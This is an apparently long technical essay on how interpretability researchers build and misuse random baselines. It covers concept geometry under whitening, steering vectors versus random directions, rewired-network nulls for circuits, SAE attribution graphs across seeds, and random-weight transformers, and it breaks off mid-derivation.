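In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two directions chosen uniformly at random averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The activations of Gemma-2B, a small open language model, have 2,048 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 0.02 in magnitude. Two concept directions in such a space would therefore usually be nearly perpendicular even if they were random.

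In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model represents concepts in a certain ideal way, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and likewise for other categories and subcategories. They tested this on the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a probability for each token. They first whitened the vectors, which removes correlations and makes the variance equal in every direction.

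*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening produces this result almost by itself. If the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, with length 1. Take any category of m tokens and any s of them as a subcategory, and represent each by the average of its token vectors. The dot product of the two averages is s × (1/m) × (1/s) = 1/m. The category's dot product with itself is also 1/m. The category is therefore exactly perpendicular to the difference between the two, even if somebody made up both at random. (The critique's own example adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation, but averages fit the definition in Park and colleagues' paper.)

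Gemma has far more tokens (about 256,000) than dimensions, so the relation holds only approximately. The critique found much the same right angles for five nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and for an unembedding matrix with random values. "Joy" also came out roughly perpendicular to "sadness", though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The critique calls the results ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"]. A covariance-matched null would not have revealed the problem. Whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, so matched draws are the same as uniform ones. The nonsense categories are a better null because they go through the same procedure as the real ones.

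In the 2025 version of their paper, Park and colleagues include a control that shuffles which vector belongs to which token. They estimated a vector for each concept from some of its words and projected other words onto it. With the real vectors, held-out words for the concept scored near 1 and random words near 0. This pattern disappeared with the shuffled vectors, which is good evidence that the concepts have directions that extend to new words. Showing that these directions are at right angles would also require cosines clearly closer to zero than those of made-up categories.

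### Random directions that resemble activations

Researchers also use random directions to judge how strongly a network responds to a change. They add a vector to the activations and compute the KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Three kinds of random direction are common. A uniform direction is equally likely to point anywhere. A norm-matched direction is a uniform one scaled to the length of the vector under test, since length affects the output but not cosine similarity. A covariance-matched direction comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so it tends to point where they vary most.

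Replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changed the model's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniform random direction, and some researchers called the SAE errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions. These changed the output about as much as the SAE errors did, though the match varied between layers. The errors had looked abnormal mainly because GPT-2 is unusually insensitive to uniform random directions.

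Earlier work had moved each activation towards a random covariance-matched one. That direction is the random activation minus the original, so following it also erases part of the original, which has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two such random activations. The directions of SAE latents had all beaten uniformly random directions, but whether they beat these matched ones depended on the type of SAE and how many latents it used per token.

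### When one dimension holds most of the variance

Covariance matching can also fail in a way that is easy to overlook. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (September 2026), Reblitz-Richardson asked whether certain directions lay inside a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from directions associated with moral content. The statistic was the length of a unit vector's projection onto the subspace, which is 1 if the vector lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

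In the Qwen model, 5 per cent of covariance-matched random directions scored above 0.92. For the cosine between two directions, the null's 95th percentile was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. A null so close to the maximum is saturated, meaning that hardly any result could exceed it. Qwen's directions for ethics and morality had a cosine of 0.90, which is below the null's 95th percentile, so it isn't evidence of a close relationship as it normally would be.

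A few dimensions with very large activations caused this. Dimension 458 accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen and dimension 788 for 32 per cent in Llama, while the largest in OLMo-3 accounted for 1.4 per cent.

Suppose one such dimension has 59 per cent of the variance, the rest is divided equally among the others, and the activations are scaled so that a typical vector has length 1. A random vector then has a typical component of √0.59 = 0.77 along the large dimension. For two such vectors, that dimension contributes about 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59 to the cosine, with either sign. The thousands of other dimensions mostly cancel out and contribute less than 0.01. Because the components vary from draw to draw, the root-mean-square cosine is lower, at about 0.40, but this is still some twenty times the 0.02 expected of uniform directions.

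Qwen's activations were more lopsided still. Reblitz-Richardson measured their participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions they effectively occupy:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If k axes share the variance equally, the ratio is k. Qwen's ratio was 1.0, so a single axis must hold at least 97 per cent of the variance. Dimension 458 can account for less than that because the axis combines several dimensions. With 99 per cent of the variance on one axis, the calculation above gives a 95th percentile of about 0.995, as in the real null.

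### Standardising the activations

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each dimension by its own standard deviation, then recompute both the directions and the null. The standard deviations should come from similar texts and token positions, excluding the few tokens with extreme activations. Rescaling raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. For OLMo-3, which had no such outliers and served as a check, the conclusion was the same before and after rescaling.

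Standardising rescales each dimension separately, which changes the angles between activation vectors, whereas rotating the activations leaves every cosine unchanged. If a model really does rely on a few high-variance dimensions, standardising shrinks them along with the artefacts.

A second remedy removes every dimension that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance, but it can give a different result from standardising. In one test, Reblitz-Richardson projected a direction linked to refusing requests onto the moral subspace. After standardising, the direction scored 0.20 and the controls scored 0.10, so it appeared to overlap with the subspace. After the large dimensions were removed, it scored 0.21 and the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests the opposite. When the remedies disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at a different token position or with a different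 prompt format, because no repair to the null can be trusted.

### A positive control that failed

A matched null can leave a test with no power even without outliers. Reblitz-Richardson also measured OLMo-3 at a token just before the model's reply, using a set of known moral directions as the positive control. The control left out each direction in turn and measured how strongly it projected onto the subspace defined by the others. These projections should have been strong, but the scores were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557.

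The activations at this position occupied few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7, but no single coordinate dominated. The largest held 0.2 per cent of the variance, and standardising lowered the null only to about 0.52. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions has a typical projection of √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace, which is about what the known moral directions scored.

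Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral directions as projecting less than random ones. This slightly overstates the difference, because 0.557 is the top of the random range and 0.45 is nearer its middle. The moral directions were indistinguishable from random ones, which is still enough to make the test useless at that position. If the test can't detect a direction known to be moral, a low score for another direction is no evidence that it isn't moral.

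The participation ratio alone can't identify such positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio before the reply was also low, but the positive control passed, scoring 0.53 against a null of 0.48. Each of these failures appeared in only one or two of the four models, all studied by the same research programme, so how common they are elsewhere is unknown. Running a positive control is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

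### Steering vectors against random ones

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often build one by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour. The usual control is a random vector of the same magnitude. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for instance, matches the magnitude separately at every token position.

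Equal length doesn't mean an equal dose. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that for small changes

side effect ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the side effect is the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, c is the length of the added vector, v is its direction, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the steering vector as for a random direction, then at equal length the steering vector disturbs the model four times as much. Some of its advantage may come from the larger disturbance. The random direction needs to be twice as long for a fair comparison.

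Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the directions until all had about the same side effect. They tested a steering vector built from 128 pairs, meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with a user's mistakes, against 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was uniform, and the second lay within the eight main axes of the activations. They made the third by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which keeps the data and the method but removes the link to the behaviour. The steering vector's effect was 4.23.

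| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector | 95th percentile of effect | Number with a larger effect than the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within eight main axes | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Signs flipped | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Directions drawn uniformly at random had an average effect of 1.12, more than a quarter of the steering vector's. Someone who compared the steering vector only with no steering would attribute that part of its effect to the concept.

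The third comparison gave p = (1 + 4)/(320 + 1) = 0.0156, which missed the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four directions that did better than the steering vector had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. This is the Narcissus effect again, because the null contains part of what it is used to test.

In the extreme case where all 128 differences pointed the same way, every sign-flipped average would lie along that same line. Once the researcher rescaled them, about half would be exact copies of the steering vector, so p would be about 0.5 despite perfect agreement between the pairs, and adding more pairs wouldn't lower it. The researcher could instead test the length of the average before rescaling, which does reflect the agreement, because a typical sign-flipped average would be only about 9 per cent (1/√128) as long as the original.

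Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the null directions align with the real one. This would also be useful for Eftekharizadeh's test, in which directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect of erasing a cue, because some of those directions may have been close to the real one.

### What beating a random direction establishes

Uniform random directions are almost perpendicular to a steering vector, so even if the vector outperforms them, many other directions might do nearly as well. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 random directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91 per cent. Outperforming uniform random directions therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found the one direction that represents the concept.

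*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector. For most traits, nearly all of the 50 additions left the effect almost unchanged. This evidence is limited because each sum still contains the whole original vector. The experiment mainly confirms that random directions do little at that strength.

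*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions, and even single neurons, rarely steered a model at a fixed strength. But when the method learned to adjust the strength to the context, they did about as well as purpose-built directions on several tasks. Much of the success on those tasks must therefore come from the learned strengths. Random directions used as a control should be fitted in the same way as the steering vector, just as Méloux and colleagues rerun the whole method on every null network.

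Comparing a vector with random directions also cannot establish that the vector does what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 new facts in two models, scoring the answers in two ways. Each fact appeared once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. Steering improved the result in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but worsened it in three of them when the user was right. A vector that makes a model contradict people in general would be expected to have this effect.

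## Rewired networks, and tests of circuits

Researchers can compare a direction with random directions, but a circuit includes connections as well as components, so its control has to be a randomised network. Biologists have used these controls for more than twenty years to study networks of genes, proteins and neurons.

### Network motifs

In 2002 Sergei Maslov and Kim Sneppen compared networks of interacting proteins with randomly rewired copies. The same year, Ron Milo and colleagues used rewired copies to look for network motifs, small wiring patterns that occur much more often in a real network than in its rewired copies. They found one motif, the feed-forward loop, in networks of genes that regulate one another and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In this loop, X connects to both Y and Z, and Y connects to Z.

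Researchers rewire a network by swapping the targets of two connections at a time, so that A → B and C → D become A → D and C → B. After many swaps the wiring is random, but every node still has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. Ecologists use the same swap on species tables, as can be seen by writing the network as a table with senders as rows and receivers as columns.

The null needs to preserve each node's connection count because a few nodes with many connections can produce many patterns by chance. A neuron with 10 outgoing connections has 45 pairs of connections, while ten neurons with one each have none. The counts fix the number of such pairs, as site totals do in a species table, so this null can only test patterns that depend on where the connections lead, such as feed-forward loops.

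Many four-node patterns contain a feed-forward loop and may be common only because the loop is common. When testing four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues therefore also kept the number of each three-node pattern the same in the rewired networks.

The randomisation method also matters. Cutting every connection in half and joining the halves at random also keeps the counts, but it produces some networks more often than others. When a critic pointed this out, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues wrote in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"* that they had used swaps, which sample the possible networks more evenly.

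Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, then compared whole networks by how over- or under-represented each small pattern was. Several groups of apparently unrelated networks had very similar profiles. This suggested, but did not show, that evolution and engineers had selected the same building blocks.

### Motifs from layout alone

In *Comment on "Network motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) objected that the null model ignored the positions of neurons. Neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, then X is probably close to Z too. Connected triangles therefore form more often than in a rewired network, where distance plays no role. A motif could then be a by-product of layout and have no function.

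Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. According to a forum discussion of the exchange, *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*, they answered that the neurons' positions are a significant part of the result. This is reasonable if neurons lie close together because they need to connect. A null that keeps the positions would then contain part of the effect under test, which is the Narcissus effect again. But the original test still can't show that the pattern has a function, because its null ignores distances.

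The direction of the connections provides a further test. Suppose three neighbouring neurons have one connection between each pair, and chance decides the direction of each connection. Of the eight possible arrangements, two are circles (X to Y to Z and back to X) and six are feed-forward loops, so distance alone predicts one circle for every three feed-forward loops. A network with far fewer circles needs another explanation, though this could be as simple as a general flow from sensory to motor neurons.

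Transformers have an extreme version of this flow. Within one pass through the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so every triangle in a circuit is a feed-forward loop. If a researcher rewired the circuit without regard to layers, about a quarter of the triangles would become circles. The original would then have about a third more feed-forward loops than its rewired copies, even if it had the same number of triangles.

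### Nulls weaker than existing knowledge

The dispute over layout is one case of a general problem. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that the field routinely tests new claims against nulls that omit what neuroscientists already know. He calls these nulls strawmen. A benchmark model instead keeps every feature known to be important and randomises the rest.

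Rubinov's benchmark for the mammalian cortex consists of clusters of densely connected regions and the number of connections each region has. Studies have reported further features, such as a "rich club" of highly connected regions that are connected to one another. But clusters and highly connected regions together are enough to produce a rich club, and the usual null model for rich clubs keeps the connection counts without the clusters.

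Rubinov demonstrates the difference on an invented network, using a feature he calls a controllable core. The network scores 3.02 for this feature. Null networks that keep only the connection counts have a median score of 2.72, so the core is significant (p < 0.01). Null networks that also keep the clusters have a median of 3.00, and the core is no longer significant (p = 0.36).

To estimate how common the problem is, Rubinov read 235 articles published in ten journals from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 61 per cent used a network model of the brain. Of the articles that did, 56 per cent (95 per cent interval 48 to 64) accepted at least one new feature without testing it against known features that probably explained it, and another 10 per cent were unclear. If the same shares hold for the 11,395 articles that a broader search found for 2013 to 2022, more than 3,000 studies are affected.

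That total is rough. The ten journals may not be typical, and one person decided which features were redundant. Rubinov also counted a study if any of its analyses had the problem, even an analysis tangential to the study's conclusions.

His standard is demanding. He lists Elsayed and Cunningham's covariance-matched surrogates among the strongest nulls in systems neuroscience, but notes that they still omit known biology, such as the links between vision and movement. Interpretability researchers have less established knowledge to put into a benchmark, but they know the architecture exactly, and a null for circuits should at least include it.

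### The first formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test circuits statistically in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each edge connects one component's output to the input of a later component. A circuit is a subset of the edges that leads from the input to the output.

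They first tested three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On a random input, each should have about an even chance of outscoring the other (between 40 and 60 per cent).
- Independence: without the circuit, what remains of the model should know nothing about the task. Its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
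- Minimality: no edge should be superfluous. To find out how little a superfluous edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added edges at a time, and recorded the change in score. Each real edge then had to matter more than most of these.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, built with Tracr, a program that compiles a known algorithm into transformer weights. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit predicts a later year for the end of a war that began in 1973, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

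| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Scores identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |

The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly more than the random ones. For the other two circuits that failed, Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges and measured how faithful the remaining circuit was. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful after losing about half of its edges, and removing about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's edges had little effect.

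Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, which also happens when the test has too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens. Their independence test also omits the 1 that should be added when calculating a permutation p-value, which may be why the greater-than circuit has a p-value of 0.000.

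### Random reference circuits

No circuit found in a trained model passed all three tests, so Shi and colleagues also tried easier tests that compare the circuit with random circuits. To make a random circuit, they take a random walk through the model from input to output, add the walk's edges to the circuit, and repeat until the circuit is large enough. They made 100 random circuits for each test.

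The test statistic is the number of random circuits, out of 100, that the real one beats on faithfulness. The null hypothesis is that the real circuit has less than a 90 per cent chance of beating a random one. If the chance were exactly 90 per cent, the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution, and the real circuit would win 95 or more times with probability 5.8 per cent and 96 or more times with probability 2.4 per cent. The circuit therefore needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level.

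This p-value is easy to misread. A circuit that beats all 100 random circuits gets a p-value of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, yet a circuit picked by the same random walk would beat 100 others 1 time in 101. The tiny p-value is strong evidence only that the circuit is in the top tenth of random circuits.

Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 90 per cent. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size drawn from the rest of the model. This did not hold for the docstring circuit when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

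For the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, removing the entire model changed the scores less than removing the circuit alone, which suggests caution about the damage measure. Removing a component here means replacing its output with its output on an altered prompt, for example one where the war began in 1901. Removing everything is therefore the same as running the model on the altered prompt, while removing only the circuit mixes the two prompts, which may disturb the model more. The reversal disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the outputs to zero instead.

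### Why random circuits are easy to beat

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, because a random edge set almost never leaves a working model.

If a task needs three particular edges, a random set that keeps 5 per cent of the model's edges contains all three about 1 time in 8,000. If a task needs 50 particular edges, even a random set that keeps 90 per cent of the edges contains all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. So when a circuit beats random circuits that are nearly as big as the model, this may be because almost every random circuit lacks an edge the task needs.

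A circuit missing half of the edges it needs would usually beat these broken models too. Rubinov gives the similar example of a null hypothesis that heart sounds are equally loud in still and beating hearts. Anyone can reject this hypothesis, but doing so doesn't show whether the sounds are important.

The random comparison misses differences large enough to matter. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same automated search and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out inputs. In one group of these pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Both circuits in such a pair could easily beat 100 random circuits.

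### A stronger null for a circuit

A better null would start from the circuit and swap its edges, as Maslov and Sneppen did with protein networks. The swaps change which components send to which, but keep the circuit's components, with their types and layers, and its total number of edges. Each component also keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections.

The swap must respect the order of the layers. In the table, head 2.4 is head number 4 in layer 2.

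| | Two edges of the circuit | After exchanging targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.3 → 5.1 and 2.4 → 7.6 | 0.3 → 7.6 and 2.4 → 5.1 | Both edges run forwards, so accept |
| Illegal | 0.3 → 5.1 and 6.2 → 7.6 | 0.3 → 7.6 and 6.2 → 5.1 | Layer 6 can't feed layer 5, so reject |

A swap is also illegal if it would duplicate an edge that the circuit already has. When a proposed swap is illegal, the researcher should leave the circuit unchanged but still count the attempt as a step. Leaving these attempts out of the count would favour circuits with many legal swaps. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, which determine which positions it reads from and what it copies. Each input should count as its own receiver, so that a swap can't replace an edge into a query input with one into a value input.

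Swaps also preserve the total number of layers that the edges span, but they can change the mix of short and long edges. In the legal example, the edges span 5 + 5 layers before the swap and 7 + 3 after it. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' objection could apply to this change. A researcher who suspects that edge length matters could allow only swaps between receivers in the same layer, which leave the set of lengths unchanged.

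This null tests a claim about wiring. If the rewired circuits are as faithful as the original, the researcher may have found the right components, but has no evidence for the connections drawn between them. It also helps to scramble the circuit gradually, as Gotelli did with a table of species, and report how quickly faithfulness falls as the number of swaps grows. A rapid fall after a few swaps is better evidence for the wiring than a comparison with thoroughly scrambled circuits, because most of those may be broken.

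To test a claim about the components, the researcher can instead keep the wiring diagram and replace each head with another from the same layer, which preserves the layer order. Many heads do very little on a given prompt, so the replacements also need to be matched on activity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) includes a control of this kind for sets of heads. It replaces each chosen head with one drawn from the four heads in the same layer whose outputs are closest in size.

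Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor, so computing time is manageable. Small circuits are a harder problem because they can be rewired in only a few ways. If layer order allows only 12 different wirings of a circuit, counting the original, the p-value can't fall below 1/12.

### Repeating the search on permuted data

Even well-matched random circuits differ from the real circuit in that they weren't selected by a search, so Méloux and colleagues' rule of rerunning the whole method on every null sample applies here too.

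Li and colleagues did this in October 2026 with what they call a selection-matched null. They studied how Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 attention heads, responds to meaningless evidence. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 A's and a request for the word "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is how much the model's preference between the words changes when the number of B's rises from 50 to 150.

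Their search for the heads responsible works as follows.

1. Rank all 384 heads by how much each appears to contribute to the count effect, and keep 192.
2. Ablate each of these heads, and also replace its output with its average output from prompts with the other count. Keep the 48 heads that account for the effect best.
3. Build a set from these one head at a time, always adding the head that most improves the set as a whole, up to 12 heads.

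The final sets removed between 65.5 and 91.6 per cent of the count effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed between 2 and 7 per cent.

For the selection-matched null, Li and colleagues paired each prompt containing 150 B's with one containing 50, and tossed a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its "high" and "low" labels. They then repeated the entire search on the relabelled data, including the ranking, and scored the heads it chose. They did this 99 times, and no run reached the score of 2.69 obtained with the true labels. That gives p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 runs.

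They could do this for only one of their four symbol orders, the random one. With all the B's first, for instance, each count has only one possible prompt, so the 96 pairs in the evaluation data are all copies of one pair. Exchanging that pair's labels reverses the sign of the count effect but doesn't change its size, which the score depends on. Li and colleagues required at least eight different pairs.

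The p-value is valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the method's name suggests. The test confirms that the heads account for part of a real effect, but it doesn't measure how much of their success is due to the search. The score measures how much of the count effect the heads account for, so it can't be larger than that effect. The count effect was about 3.2 with true labels, but with random labels the differences between pairs mostly cancel out, leaving a typical effect of 3.2/√96, or 0.33. A random labeling could have reached 2.69 only if at least 89 of the 96 coins had fallen the same way. A set of heads that accounted for only a third of the real effect would very probably have passed as well.

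As a side check, Li and colleagues score the null runs' heads on the true labels, but this has the opposite problem. If every pair of prompts shows much the same effect, random labels shrink each head's apparent contribution by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, so the search may choose the same heads as before. Sign-flipped steering vectors fail for the same reason when all the differences between pairs point the same way. One alternative is to keep the true labels and run step 3 on 48 heads drawn at random from the same layers, which would show how good a set the search can build from ordinary heads.

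Testing the chosen heads on a new task avoids the difficulty. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers. They then ablated these heads while the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is not closed", and judged which state had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. The search used no reports, so its flexibility can't explain why ablating the chosen heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. Li and colleagues point out that the heads might still only help to produce the words "yes" and "no".

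### Attribution graphs from different seeds

Many recent circuits consist of SAE latents instead of heads. Researchers find them using an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each latent influences later latents and the model's output. But a random seed determines an SAE's starting weights, and two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different latents. A finding about the model should hold whichever seed is used.

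In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026), Karl Li measured how much of a graph does survive. The study used TopK SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active per token. Six training runs had different seeds, and two more had the same starting weights but received the training data in a different order.

To compare two runs, Li described each latent of the first as a combination of a few latents from the second, then used these combinations to rebuild the first run's graph from the second's. The score for the result is

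score = 1 − (squared size of the error) / (squared size of the original graph)

so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than an empty graph.

| What Li rebuilt, and from what | Average score between seeds |
|---|---|
| Whole graph, matching latents one to one | 0.22 |
| Whole graph, using combinations of latents | 0.57 |
| Graph of active latents, from all latents of the other run | 0.85 |
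| Graph of active latents, from only the active latents of the other run | 0.47 |

The last row is closest to how researchers compare graphs, since a graph normally includes only active latents. At a score of 0.47, the error is √0.53 ≈ 0.73 times as large as the graph.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from the TopK cut-off. Suppose a latent ranks 30th on some token in one run, and its counterpart ranks 34th in the other. Their values may be almost equal, but only the first is in the graph. When Li restored the tenth of the inactive latents nearest the cut-off, this recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered only 11 per cent. The two runs with the same starting weights lost almost as much from the cut-off (0.34, compared with 0.38), so fixing the seed wouldn't make the graphs stable.

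Combinations do better than one-to-one matching because the runs often divide up the same information differently. Two runs may cover the same plane, for example, but with axes at different angles. Only 20 per cent of the directions of latents in one run matched a single direction in another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that latents which rarely reappear under a new seed still lie in subspaces that reappear.

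In every pair of runs, Li's combinations also beat permuted combinations and random combinations with equally few latents. These are weak nulls, much like random subgraphs, because a random combination has no reason to resemble the latent it stands for. Beating them shows that the runs have something in common, but not how much of the advantage over one-to-one matching comes from the extra freedom to combine latents. Measuring that would require fitting combinations in the same way to an unrelated dictionary.

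The cut-off also makes a single graph unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions. In five public pairs of SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. A standard attribution graph holds the set of active latents fixed. In one of these pairs, the graph's typical error was 74 per cent of the true change in the next layer's latents. Li reduced this to 12 per cent by applying the cut-off again after the predicted change.

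The better predictions about latents didn't carry over to behaviour. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li fed the predicted latents back into the model to forecast how each intervention would change the model's preference between verb forms. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

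## Language models with random weights

The controls for circuits rearrange parts of a trained network or repeat a search on relabelled data, but they do not change the learned weights. A more drastic control replaces the weights with random numbers, as Méloux and colleagues did when they tested probes on BERT.

### Image explanations that ignore the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained classifier one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. Maps of the plain gradient (how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output) changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients,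 stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Whether some other methods passed depended on the test statistic. These methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the map's values, but fell to about zero when they included them.

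Whether a saliency method passes the random-weights test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because it highlighted the right object for the trained model and produced visibly different maps for the random one. When a picture contains a single object, an edge detector and a good explanation may highlight much the same pixels.

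### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They compared each trained Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three randomised variants and a control that kept the trained weights but received noise as input.

| Network | Keeps | Destroys |
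|---|---|---|
| Fully re-randomised | Architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Everything else the model learned |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained input and output embeddings | What the layers in between learned |
| Step 0 | Architecture, and the weights Pythia had before training | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights |
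| Noise-input control | All the trained weights | Any fixed link between a token and its embedding |

In the noise-input control, every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the word "cat" enters the network as a different vector each time it appears.

Heap and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer they studied in each network, using 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, with 32 active per token. Training a subset of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

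They then measured how well a language model could describe the latents. For each of 100 random latents from each SAE, Llama-3.1-70B read texts on which the latent was active and wrote a description. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The auto-interpretability score is the chance that it rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

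In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise-input control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in larger models. The randomised networks were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations.

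One common way to evaluate an SAE is to measure how much worse a model's next-token predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. That measure was not useful for this comparison because a random network predicts so badly that the replacement makes little difference.

The step-0 networks resembled the trained models less than the re-randomised ones did, especially in the total activity of the SAE's latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because weights change in size during training. In a comparison with step 0 alone, some differences that come only from the scale of the weights would therefore have looked like effects of learning.

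### Why random networks score well

Different words still produce different activations in a language model with random weights, as they do in the random BERT. The word "serendipitous" starts from the same vector wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. "The word 'serendipitous'" is an accurate description of that latent, and the judge will score well with it. In the noise-input control, no latent can correspond to a word in this way.

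More generally, Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random layers largely preserve this. Suppose an activation vector x combines a few active features out of many:

x = Dz + noise

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z lists how active each feature is, with most entries zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

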